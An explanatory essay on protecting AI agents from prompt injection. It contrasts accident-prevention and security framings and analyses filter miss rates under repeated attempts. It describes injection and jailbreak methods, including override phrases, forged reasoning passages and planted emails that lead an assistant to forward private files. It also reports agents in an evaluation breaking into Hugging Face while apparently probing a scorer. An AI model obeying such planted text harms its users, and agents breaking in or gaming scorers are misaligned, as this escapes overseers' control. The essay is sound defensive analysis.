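# Security and Accident Prevention as Ways of Protecting AI Agents from Hostile Input

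## How hostile text reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its text output into actions, such as sending mail, running code or deleting files. Agents now write software, browse the web and handle correspondence. Each of these jobs requires them to read untrusted content, which is any text or data that someone other than the agent's user or its operator (the company or person who built and runs it) could have written. Most of this content is harmless, but some contains instructions that a stranger has planted, hoping the agent will follow them. To prevent agents from following such instructions, engineers can draw on accident prevention or computer security, which lead to different judgements about which defences are good enough.

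An email assistant, for example, might have permission to read its user's inbox, open the user's private files, and send mail in the user's name. These permissions are ordinary, and the assistant needs at least two of them to find a flight number in last week's mail and send it to the user's partner.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes this loop for the company's coding agent, and the same steps apply to the email assistant. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the operator's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates further tokens from these, and the software translates them back into text. The result is either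 a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out an action. If it is a tool call, the software performs the action, appends whatever the action returns to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of making another tool call.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model's first output is a tool call to read the inbox. The software fetches five messages and adds their full text to the prompt. The model may then output the summary or another tool call, perhaps to open a file that one of the messages mentions.

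As Bolin explains, a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. A message that the assistant fetched at the start is therefore still in the prompt when the model generates every later call. It also remains there when the user moves on to another request, because the software keeps the history until it grows too long and has to be condensed. The model only produces a request to send an email, and ordinary software executes it, so a developer can place a check between the two steps.

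### One sequence of tokens

The parts of a prompt come from different sources, but the model receives them as one sequence. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format documents the exact layout for its gpt-oss models. One example begins with general settings, the operator's instructions to use a friendly tone, and a list of weather functions. Then come a user's question about San Francisco, the model's tool call, and the returned reading of sunshine and 20 degrees. The software joins all of this into a single string, and the model continues from the end of it. Only marker tokens separate the messages, showing where each one starts, which role it belongs to and where it ends. In the email assistant, the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model in the same string.

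The consequences became public in September 2022, when prompts had no roles. Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he told GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model.

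The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after the first examples. He modelled the name on SQL injection, an older attack on database queries that programs assemble from strings. He pointed out that developers were already building commercial services by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) reported both the demonstration and the name on 16 September. By then, people had already used the attack on a public Twitter bot, which a recruitment start-up had released to answer any mention of remote work using GPT-3. Users quickly got it to announce, among other things, that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

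Model developers have since assigned ranked roles to the parts of the prompt. In the harmony format, the system settings rank highest, followed by the operator, the user, the model's own earlier output, and the content that tools return. An instruction inside an email arrives as tool output, so anything the user has asked for should override it. But the model only learns to follow this ranking in training, and no program compares the two instructions and removes the lower-ranked one.

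The habit of relying on role markers can fail, as it did with GPT-4. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, used the system role to tell the model to translate into French, then typed "system" in the user's field, followed by a new order to write in pirate English. GPT-4 wrote in pirate English. Training has improved a good deal since then, but a more recent study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by Willison (2026) in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, found that models still rely more on a passage's style than on its role marker. One of their attacks asked for a guide to making a drug and mentioned that the user was wearing a green shirt. It then added a passage, written like a model's private reasoning, which claimed that policy allowed such help for anyone dressed in green. Text of this kind could lead gpt-oss-20b, which uses the harmony format, to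 act against its training. When the researchers reworded the forged passages to remove that style, the average success rate of the attacks in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, according to the passage Willison quotes.

A model can treat data as instructions even when no attacker is involved. *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison's collected posts on the subject, describes a chatbot that someone built in June 2024 to answer questions from the documentation of one of his programs. When its builder asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved old release notes containing a sample command that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil.

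### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is content written to make an agent that reads it act for the writer and against its user's intent. This definition best fits the indirect form, in which an attacker writes a web page, document or email, an agent reads it on behalf of an innocent user, and that user is harmed. In the 2022 cases, which were direct, the attacker typed into the application's own input field and overrode the instructions of the operator, who was the one harmed. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their survey *Agentic AI Security*, where the attacker is the end user in the direct form and whoever owns or supplies the content in the indirect form.

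Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) published the first study of the indirect form, *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that earlier researchers had assumed the attacker was the person typing. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search, open web addresses, read and send mail, consult an address book and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. In the mail experiment, an incoming message led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them. Other assistants could then read it and do the same, spreading the text like a computer worm.

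The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, a public product that ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display. The instructions told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans for the next day, then about their work, then whether they wrote under a pen name. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them into the chat window were not blocked when they came from a page, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the session. The researchers' injections into a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs. The study established that the route exists and takes little technical skill to use. However, Greshake and colleagues gave demonstrations without success rates, and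 the models they used are more than three years old, so the study does not show how often an attack succeeds against a current model.

A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer has forbidden. The user wants this result. In a March 2024 post, Willison judged that the usual damage is an embarrassing screenshot, and that the worst case is help with a crime the user could not otherwise have committed. He distinguished jailbreaks, which target the model's own safety measures, from prompt injection, which requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text.

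| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Whose wishes it overrides | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the application | The operator's | The operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party whose content the agent reads | The user's | The user |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model developer's | The developer's reputation, or people whom the forbidden output helps to hurt |

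Writers do not always separate the two terms as the table does. Chhabra and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking under one heading, and they count unintended cases like the gerbil as injection too. The techniques also overlap, since a jailbreaking method can sometimes defeat a defence against injection. The distinction still matters in practice, because a detector trained on jailbreaks learns to recognise requests for forbidden things, such as a napalm recipe presented as a grandmother's bedtime story. Willison's example of an injection, a request to search the mailbox for the latest sales figures and forward them, contains nothing forbidden. It is theft when it comes from a stranger, but the user can make the same request in identical words as a normal errand.

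### A stranger's message in the inbox

In the email assistant example, the user asks for a summary of five messages, one of which is from an unknown sender. Below a line about an invoice, the sender has written an instruction to find the file with the staff salaries and forward it to an address that the sender controls. The software adds all five messages to the prompt. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, it outputs the summary, perhaps with a remark about an odd request. If it does, it outputs a tool call to open the salary file. The software opens the file and adds its contents to the prompt, and the model then makes another tool call to send them to the sender's address. The assistant is permitted to make each of these calls, and on another day the user might have wanted it to. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets to use its legitimate permissions.

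An attacker who sends a hostile email needs only the user's address and doesn't have to break into anything. The email goes straight to its target, while a hostile web page reaches the agent only if a search or a user leads the agent to it.

In April 2023, Willison described a hypothetical attack on a prototype assistant he had seen that searched its owner's mail and sent replies. He asked what it would do if it received a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an attacker and then delete them. By mid-2025, this kind of attack had become a catalogued vulnerability in a commercial product. Chhabra and colleagues report that the EchoLeak exploit used infected emails to make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

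Current models are much harder to fool. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to extract a secret from it. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret. The result surprised Willison, who took it as a sign that the developers' training against injection was having an effect. He still advised against deploying an assistant where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

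One of the two ways to defend against the stranger's message is to filter it. An input filter sits between the fetched mail and the prompt, where it examines content and can block or flag it before the agent acts on it. Training the model to ignore planted orders serves the same purpose. OpenAI combined such measures in the browsing agent it released in October 2025, but its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged in a statement that Willison reproduces that prompt injection remained "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

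The other approach is to limit what the assistant can do. The operator can withhold permission to open private files while the assistant is reading mail from strangers, or use ordinary software to enforce a rule that mail goes only to addresses in the user's contacts. Such a rule applies regardless of what the model has read. Willison recommended this approach in December 2023, saying that developers should assume an attacker who can get text into the system can trigger any action open to the model, and should design the system so that the damage stays small. These limits make the assistant less useful. Much of a filter's appeal is that it leaves all three permissions in place.

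According to Willison, filters that stop 95% of attacks were already plentiful in 2023, but he thought them inadequate because an attacker would find the remaining 5%. Others would consider such a filter a good defence, and a better one with each further percentage point. They disagree about whether a filter that stops most hostile messages can make an assistant secure when an attacker can rewrite a blocked message and send it again.

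## What separates an attack from an accident

A hostile email and an honest newsletter can both cause an email assistant to send a private file to the wrong person, and the two failures may look alike in its logs. The hostile sender, unlike the newsletter's writer, will revise the next message to mislead the assistant more effectively. Researchers who studied fraud against banks and broadcasters explained why attacks and accidents call for different defences long before language models could read mail.

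### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

A cryptographic protocol is a short exchange of messages, usually two to five, by which machines identify each other or authorise a payment. Protocols are hard to get right despite being so short. In the mid-1990s, the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham explained why in *Programming Satan’s Computer*. Researchers had kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after their publication. One error went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. Anderson and Needham attributed this difficulty to an opponent who controls the network and can alter any message on it. Writing a protocol for such a network means programming what they called Satan's computer, a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

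Its counterpart is Murphy's computer, named after the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. This is the ordinary case of a more or less sound machine running a program that probably has mistakes. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote that a reliable program has to work despite random errors, while a secure program has to work despite an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

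Anderson and Needham give a bank fraud as one example of a protocol failure. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to pay out limited sums overnight, when its mainframes were too busy with other work to answer queries. It therefore encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip, alongside the account number. The cash machines had a copy of the key, so they could check the PIN a customer typed against the one on the card.

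A criminal with access to a card-encoding machine withdrew a victim's money without breaking any encryption. He changed the account number on his own card to the victim's, left the encrypted PIN unchanged, and typed his own PIN. He taught the method to others. After at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity, the bank stopped offline processing altogether.

The design failed because nothing tied the PIN to the account number. Random damage would hardly ever have exposed this. A worn strip is usually unreadable, and if wear did turn one valid account number into another, the cardholder would not know whose account was being charged. A person with an encoding machine could make that change whenever he wanted cash. Interbank standards already required the encrypted PIN to include the account number, but the bank's system was older than the standards.

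Anderson and Needham's main advice was to be explicit. A protocol's messages should state any names, data types and signs of freshness their meaning depends on, and designers should write down their assumptions and goals. The role markers in an AI agent's prompt are an attempt to be explicit in this way, but no program enforces them. The email assistant therefore still has no reliable link between an instruction and its author, much as the bank had none between a PIN and an account.

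### Why tolerating any fault is not enough

Some engineers plan for accidents in which parts of a system behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending contradictory messages to their neighbours. Methods for keeping the system correct in such cases are called Byzantine fault tolerance. The usual technique is to run several copies of a component, called replicas, and act on the result that enough of them agree on. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007), in a draft chapter of a security textbook, gave three reasons why these methods don't cover attacks, even though arbitrary behaviour includes malicious behaviour.

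Accident-prevention methods aim almost exclusively at producing correct output on time. They typically ignore confidentiality and the need to prove to outsiders where an output came from. An email assistant that summarized the morning's mail correctly and on time would meet that goal even if it also sent the salary file to a stranger.

Replication can also make secrets easier to steal, because each replica is another place to steal them from. Even when the replicated data is not secret, each replica may have to hold secret cryptographic keys.

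Schneider's remaining reason is that the methods assume replicas fail independently. This is reasonable for machines that are in different places and share only a narrow connection, since a burnt-out power supply in one doesn't affect the others. But an attack that defeats one replica will probably defeat the others if the attacker repeats it. Schneider concluded that straightforward replication helps a system tolerate faults but not attacks.

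### Intent and response

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two fields by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system preserves confidentiality (only authorised people learn its secrets), integrity (nobody tampers with its data or workings) and availability (it runs when its users need it).

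They propose these definitions because usage varies so much. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, for example, counts malicious use as a safety problem. Under the intent test, the stranger's email about the salary file is a security problem, while it is a safety problem if the assistant confuses two people named Kim and sends the file to the wrong one.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She includes a checksum *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob receives a possibly damaged message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares it with *S*. If noise has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, can replace the message with her own and compute a new checksum to match, so Bob's comparison succeeds.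 To stop her, Alice can use a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that she shares with Bob. Without the key, Eve cannot compute a matching code for her own message.

The example shows why the two problems need different tools, but Eve's intent explains little of the difference. If Eve wished Bob harm but could only flip bits at random, the checksum would catch her changes as reliably as it catches noise. It fails only when she adapts her message to Bob's check by recomputing the checksum.

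One way to separate an attack from an accident is a response test, which depends on whether the cause of a failure adapts to the defence. The accident framing covers failures whose causes do not respond to the defence, while the security framing covers failures brought about by someone who chooses inputs in response to it. This division fits Schneider's observation that natural events break components at rates nobody controls, operators' mistakes depend on their training and the interface, and design errors depend on the size of the system and the skill of its developers. Attackers differ because they stand to gain from a failure, and a system becomes more attractive to them as people come to depend on it.

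*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes the same difference as two kinds of optimisation. Both can be written in terms of *L*(*d*, *x*), the loss when a system with defence *d* receives input *x*. Accident prevention is usually a risk minimisation problem, where the aim is to find the *d* that minimises the average of *L*(*d*, *x*) over inputs from some distribution *D*. Security is a minimax game, where the aim is to find the *d* that minimises the largest *L*(*d*, *x*) an attacker can cause.

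In the accident problem, *D* stays the same whichever defence the designer picks, so records of past inputs are a fair guide to future ones. They become a poor guide when an attacker picks *x* based on *d*. As Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker may be able to cause every time a failure that would occur by chance once in a million times.

Intent still matters for assigning blame. Qi and colleagues compare a company that released a model without guardrails with one that followed best practice but whose users broke through the guardrails and used the model harmfully. They think, with caveats, that a US court could hold the first company liable for the harm, but that the users' actions might break the causal link to the second. A court therefore has to consider what people meant to do, while an engineer choosing between a checksum and an authentication code needs to know whether anyone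 will recompute the checksum.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a colleague emails the user to ask that the salary file go to the company's accountants. The user asks the assistant only for a summary, but the assistant treats the colleague's request as an order and sends the file. The mechanism is the same as in the theft, but both tests classify this as an accident because the colleague meant no harm and will not reword the next email to get around a filter.

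Chhabra and colleagues count such cases as prompt injection, and add that a badly worded request from the user or the gradual drift of a long conversation can also override an agent's instructions. A filter helps little, since the colleague's email contains nothing it should block. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about failures on harmless input in general, and argues that the remedy must come from the agent's architecture and runtime controls.

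A security engineer would still take the misread email seriously. It shows that a sentence in the inbox can cause the assistant to send a file, and a stranger can write the same sentence on purpose. Lin and colleagues describe this as a safety flaw turning into a security risk, and give an overly trusting system as an example. The operator may therefore have to fix the weakness even if an accident once a year would be tolerable.

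A prank is harder to classify. If someone hides a line on a personal web page telling any AI model that reads it to answer in rhyme, the intent test is inconclusive, because the prankster intends the effect but means no harm and expects no gain. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area of this kind, in which casual users give a system adversarial input out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

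Under the response test, whether a prank is a security problem depends on what the prankster does next. If the prankster writes the line once and forgets it, it becomes a fixed feature of the web, like a misprinted road sign, and an engineer can estimate how often agents will run into it. If pranksters check which lines work and share improved versions, the security framing applies even though nobody is malicious. Security engineers have long planned for people who are not out for gain. Schneider reproduces a list of threats, based on the work of a US Defense Science Board task force, that starts with unintentional blunders and hackers who enjoy a technical challenge and puts criminals and spies later.

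A thief might mail one fixed injection to a million addresses. The intent is criminal, so this is an attack under Lin and colleagues' definition. By the response test, however, the injection behaves like a hazard with a stable frequency. A filter that catches it today will keep catching it, and counting how many copies get through gives a useful estimate of the danger. Accident prevention methods therefore work well against this attack.

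These filters work only as long as the text stays the same. Campaigns that filters stop earn their senders nothing, so over time the texts still in circulation will tend to be those that get through. Senders who cannot write a better text can get one from someone else. Schneider notes that designing an attack may take expertise or secret information, but once it exists, its designer can package it so that virtually anyone can launch it. Because the population of senders can change its texts even when a single campaign does not, a filter's operator has to apply the response test to the whole population over the months or years that the filter will be in use.

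A break-in can also happen without a hostile outsider. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Lin and colleagues' definitions place failures caused by a system's own misaligned objectives under safety. When an agent with such objectives enters a company's systems, the company still suffers a break-in, although no person intended one. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, also does not treat alignment failures in general as attacks, and includes them only where someone has induced or implanted the behaviour or where it can be exploited as a security failure.

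The response test can settle such a case without any view on whether an agent has intentions. Under this test, the security framing applies to the barriers around an agent if its next attempt depends on what blocked the last one, because the agent is then searching those barriers for gaps. Some boundary-crossing is accidental by either test. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes agents that repeat actions, interpret tool results inconsistently and exceed their limits on harmless tasks, because small deviations add up from one step to the next. An engineer who sees only one forbidden tool call in a log may not be able to tell whether it came from this kind of drift or from a search for gaps.

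*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the important rules in the system around it. This advice applies even when it is unclear whether a stranger has deceived the model, the model has misread an honest email, or it is searching for a way past a restriction.

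The response test is hard to apply in practice because the defender must often choose a defence before seeing whether anyone will adapt to it. A reasonable default is to expect adaptation wherever the person or system causing the failure can observe the result and try again. The sender of a hostile email, for example, can see whether the stolen files arrive and can easily send another email.

### Where the framings lead to different designs

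Four common design decisions show how much depends on the choice of framing.

Retrying is a standard response to random faults. If the network loses a request, the software sends it again, and the second attempt usually succeeds because the interference has passed. Hostile text, however, stays in the inbox. A language model's output can vary between runs, so an injection that fails on the first reading may work on the third, and an assistant that rereads the whole inbox after every error gives it another chance each time. An engineer who expects attacks would limit the number of attempts, set the suspect message aside and tell the user, much as a cash machine keeps a card after several wrong PINs. Unlimited retrying is unwise even without an attacker, since *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* reports repeated attempts at an action among the failures that occur on harmless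 input.

Schneider explains that duplicating a component helps against accidents when the copies fail independently. If two filters each miss one confusing message in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in ten thousand. But two copies of the same filter have the same weaknesses, so a message that an attacker writes to get past one will also get past the other. Schneider's remedy is to build components that each resist attack, and to reduce the chance that an attack on one will succeed on the next. For the email assistant, a second filter of a different design therefore protects better than a second copy, and a deterministic check, a rule that ordinary software enforces, may protect better than either. Schneider's warning about secrets also applies, because if the second filter belongs to another company, that company's servers now receive the user's private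 mail.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks down. A system that fails open lets everything through, while one that fails closed lets nothing through. Anderson and Needham report a satellite television fraud that shows the danger of failing open. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the customer's card. If the command did not arrive, the card kept working, so bad reception did not cut off paying customers. But hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the command, and watched for free.

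The email assistant faces the same decision when its filter stops responding. An engineer who thinks only of accidents would let the mail through, since most of it is harmless and the user wants a summary. But an attacker can cause the failure deliberately. Schneider describes how attackers can overload a system so that critical tasks run late and its assumptions about timing no longer hold. Blocking all mail when the filter fails is also risky, because anyone who can stall the filter can then cut the user off from the mail. Schneider observes that a system that does nothing keeps its data confidential but is useless. A sensible compromise is to decide separately for each action. While the filter is down, the assistant might still list the senders of new messages but refuse to open files or send mail.

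Publishing a design lets other people learn from it and find its mistakes, so it is generally good practice in accident prevention. In security, it can also help an attacker. Qi and colleagues give an example from nuclear weapons policy. When the United States considered sharing its techniques with other countries, safety technology was often easier to transfer, because information about security could expose weaknesses in American systems. This required a clear line between safety and security, which was difficult to draw in negotiations with China and Russia because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both. Lin and colleagues note a similar tension in AI, where transparency helps developers find faults but may also show attackers where a model is weak.

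The value of secrecy depends on the defence. If the developer of an input filter publishes the whole filter, an attacker can test messages against a private copy until one passes, without alerting the operator. Publishing a rule that mail may go only to addresses in the user's contacts weakens it much less, because knowing the rule does not change which addresses it allows. Similarly, the authentication code in the example of Alice and Bob still works if Eve knows exactly how it is computed, provided that she does not know the key.

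### Treating both causes together

Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to begin by dividing failures by cause. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) propose analysing the structure that leaves a system open to threats, rather than the threats themselves. They argue this partly because investigators may never establish whether someone meant to cause a loss, and because designers control the system's design but have little control over who might attack it. They also argue that there are far fewer losses to prevent than threats that could cause them.

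STPA-Sec adds security to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use to find hazards in aircraft, power plants and medical devices. To apply it to an email assistant, analysts would start with a short list of unacceptable losses, such as private data reaching someone who has no right to it. They would then draw the control structure, in which the user instructs the assistant, the assistant issues tool calls, and the software carries them out and reports back.

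Next, the analysts look for control actions that could lead to a loss. An action can be harmful in itself, such as mailing the salary file to an outsider. It can also be missing when the system needs it, come too early or too late, or go on too long. The analysts add deliberate causes to the accidental ones only in the last step, when they work out how each harmful action could come about.

This ordering rests on a theory of how losses happen. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and many losses occur when that model is wrong. A crew may fire on a friendly aircraft because it has lost contact with the aircraft or because an enemy has fed it false information, but the harmful action is the same. Similarly, the email assistant may send the salary file because it has misread a colleague or because a stranger has planted an instruction. Withdrawing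 its permission to mail files would prevent the loss in both cases.

The bank fraud supports this view, since every cash machine worked as designed. Leveson (2020) argues more generally that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. Anderson and Needham's evidence also tends to support her argument. Surveys of banking systems and electricity meters had found that the great majority of real security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management. A careful analysis of the system could have caught many of these blunders without a detailed description of the attacker.

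The evidence for the method is uneven. In comparisons with older hazard analysis techniques, STPA identified the same ways a loss could occur and many more, apparently with less effort. In its early years, STPA-Sec had only promising case studies to support it and had not yet been formally compared with teams of professional attackers.

Schneider recommends the opposite order. He warns against designing defences before identifying the threats, because the system may then defend against the wrong adversary. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since STPA-Sec also considers attackers before it finishes, but the order affects what an analyst notices. An analyst can tell from a list of losses that outgoing mail needs a control, but not whether an input filter is strong enough, which depends on whether anyone will study the filter and write input that gets past it. Two scenarios that end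 in the same loss can therefore require controls of very different strength, and the analyst needs the response test to distinguish them.

Qi and colleagues keep the two disciplines separate and argue that AI risk management needs both. They show how easily attention to one can lead to neglect of the other. In the technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of the model's own security problems. Medical device manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their products when the US Food and Drug Administration found it necessary to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014. Conversely, a team that cares only about determined attackers may reject a simple measure because such attackers can get past it, even though it would have prevented many accidents.

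The two goals can also conflict. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs made to cause errors, improves its worst-case performance but can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Qi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess protective measures separately with and without an adversary, so that a failure against attackers does not hide a real reduction in accidents. By that standard, a filter for the email assistant needs two tests, one on ordinary mail and one on mail from people who have studied the filter.

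## What a failure rate means when someone is trying to cause the failure

Willison (2025) observed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that companies selling input filters almost always claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which he called "very much a failing grade" in web application security. He had rejected even a 99% catch rate in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), written days after he named prompt injection, because attackers look for the remaining 1% and find it.

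Willison takes his standard from SQL injection, which has a complete fix. A program that uses parameterised queries sends the database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Willison (2025) says parameterised queries work every time if developers apply them correctly, and that a developer who makes a mistake can correct it and return to 100%. This is his reply to an argument he often hears, that no security fix is perfect and 99% is therefore worth having. If parameterised queries worked only 99% of the time, he argues, nothing that depends on a relational database would be safe.

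The comparison shows that a similar problem has a better kind of fix, but not that 99% is always too low. Banks still rely on PINs, even though a thief can guess one. Willison himself allowed in 2022 that 95% might be good enough for some applications. Whether 99% is a failing grade depends on what the figure measures, how many times an attacker can try, and how much harm a single success does.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

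Accident prevention and security judge a defence *d* by different summaries of *L*(*d*, *x*), the loss on input *x*:

- *R*(*d*), the average of *L*(*d*, *x*) over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution *D*
- *W*(*d*, *B*), the largest *L*(*d*, *x*) over the inputs that an attacker who knows *d* can find within a budget *B* of time, money and attempts

For an input filter, let the loss be 1 when a hostile message gets through and 0 when the filter stops it. If *D* is a collection of hostile messages, *R* is the filter's miss rate. A filter that misses 100 messages in a test of 10,000 has an *R* of 1%. Its *W* is 1 if the attacker can find one message that gets through, and 0 otherwise.

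A maximum can't be smaller than an average over the same inputs, so a poor test score implies poor security too, provided that attackers can find messages like those in the test. But a good score sets no upper limit on *W*. Suppose that two filters each miss 100 of the 10,000 messages, so both score 99%. The first filter's misses have nothing in common, while the second misses every message in Welsh and catches all the rest. An attacker may have no better plan against the first filter than to keep trying, but anyone who discovers the gap in the second can get through every time by writing in Welsh.

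An agent that fails less often than another against fixed attacks can fail more often when the attacker adapts, so an average failure rate can mislead anyone choosing between them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections that agents meet on the web, includes a test of seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections reached the attacker's goal in 2.05% of tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 0.49% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe. When the attack could revise its text over up to 64 attempts per task, the rates were 30.66% for Sonnet 5 and 65.23% for GPT-5.5.

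Even a perfect score is an average of this kind. In the public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant, none of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. A standard rule of thumb for zero successes in *n* independent trials puts the true success rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 0.05%. That limit applies only to attempts like those the 2,000 participants made, not to an attacker using a method none of them thought of.

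### Repeated attempts

If a filter misses each hostile message with probability *p*, independently of the others, it catches all *k* messages with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Share of hostile messages the filter catches | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
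| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |

If a defense has a miss rate of *p*, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of success. Cutting the miss rate to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. This may be enough protection if each attempt costs a thousand dollars, but an email costs almost nothing to send, and a program can write three thousand variants as easily as three hundred.

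The formula overstates the risk when the attempts resemble each other. In the extreme case, a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block a message the thousandth time if it blocked it the first time. More often, some targets are easy and others hard. Statisticians model this by giving each target its own success probability θ and treating attempts on that target as independent given θ. Both *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) and *The Great Pretender* (2026) model repeated jailbreak attempts this way. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 minus the average of (1 − θ)^*k* over the targets. Any spread in θ makes this chance lower than the simple formula gives for the same average θ.

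For instance, if one assistant in ten has a 10% chance of failure per attempt and the other nine never fail, the average per attempt is still 1%. But an attacker who makes a hundred attempts on an assistant picked at random has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% under the simple formula, because the attacker will almost certainly succeed against a susceptible assistant and never against the others.

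Published results show the same pattern. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where independent attempts would give about 38%. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independence would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so the error from assuming it grows with the number of attempts. Attempts can also be close to independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that resending one effective prompt ten times to a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had a 93.6% chance of success, not far below the 99% or more that independent attempts would give.

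The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by one percentage point. The probability of at least one success is then 43% after ten attempts and 90% after twenty, while the formula gives 9.6% and 18%.

The two errors can occur in the same experiment. Based on the fixed-injection rates in *BrowseSafe++*, the formula predicts that an attacker with 64 attempts will succeed on 73% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 27% against GPT-5.5. The measured rates were 31% and 65%, so the prediction was about 40 points too high for Sonnet 5 and about 40 points too low for GPT-5.5. An operator who knows only the single-attempt rate therefore cannot tell whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the risk.

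A message that gets past a filter for one user can also get past it for others. If 10,000 people use a filter that misses 1% of the hostile messages in a test set, and each person receives a different hostile message, about 100 of the messages get through. But an attacker with an account can test messages on it until one passes, then send that one to everybody. If the filter's decision depends only on the text, all 10,000 copies get through, even though the miss rate on the test set is still 1%.

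### Two filters in a row

Engineers who distrust a component often add another. *The Economist* recommended this attitude to AI developers in September 2025, pointing to Victorian engineers who overbuilt because they couldn't rely on the quality of their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, mostly accepted the comparison for software built on language models, whose behaviour varies from run to run, but thought it wrong for security. Attackers search for a system's weakest point, which traffic on a bridge doesn't do.

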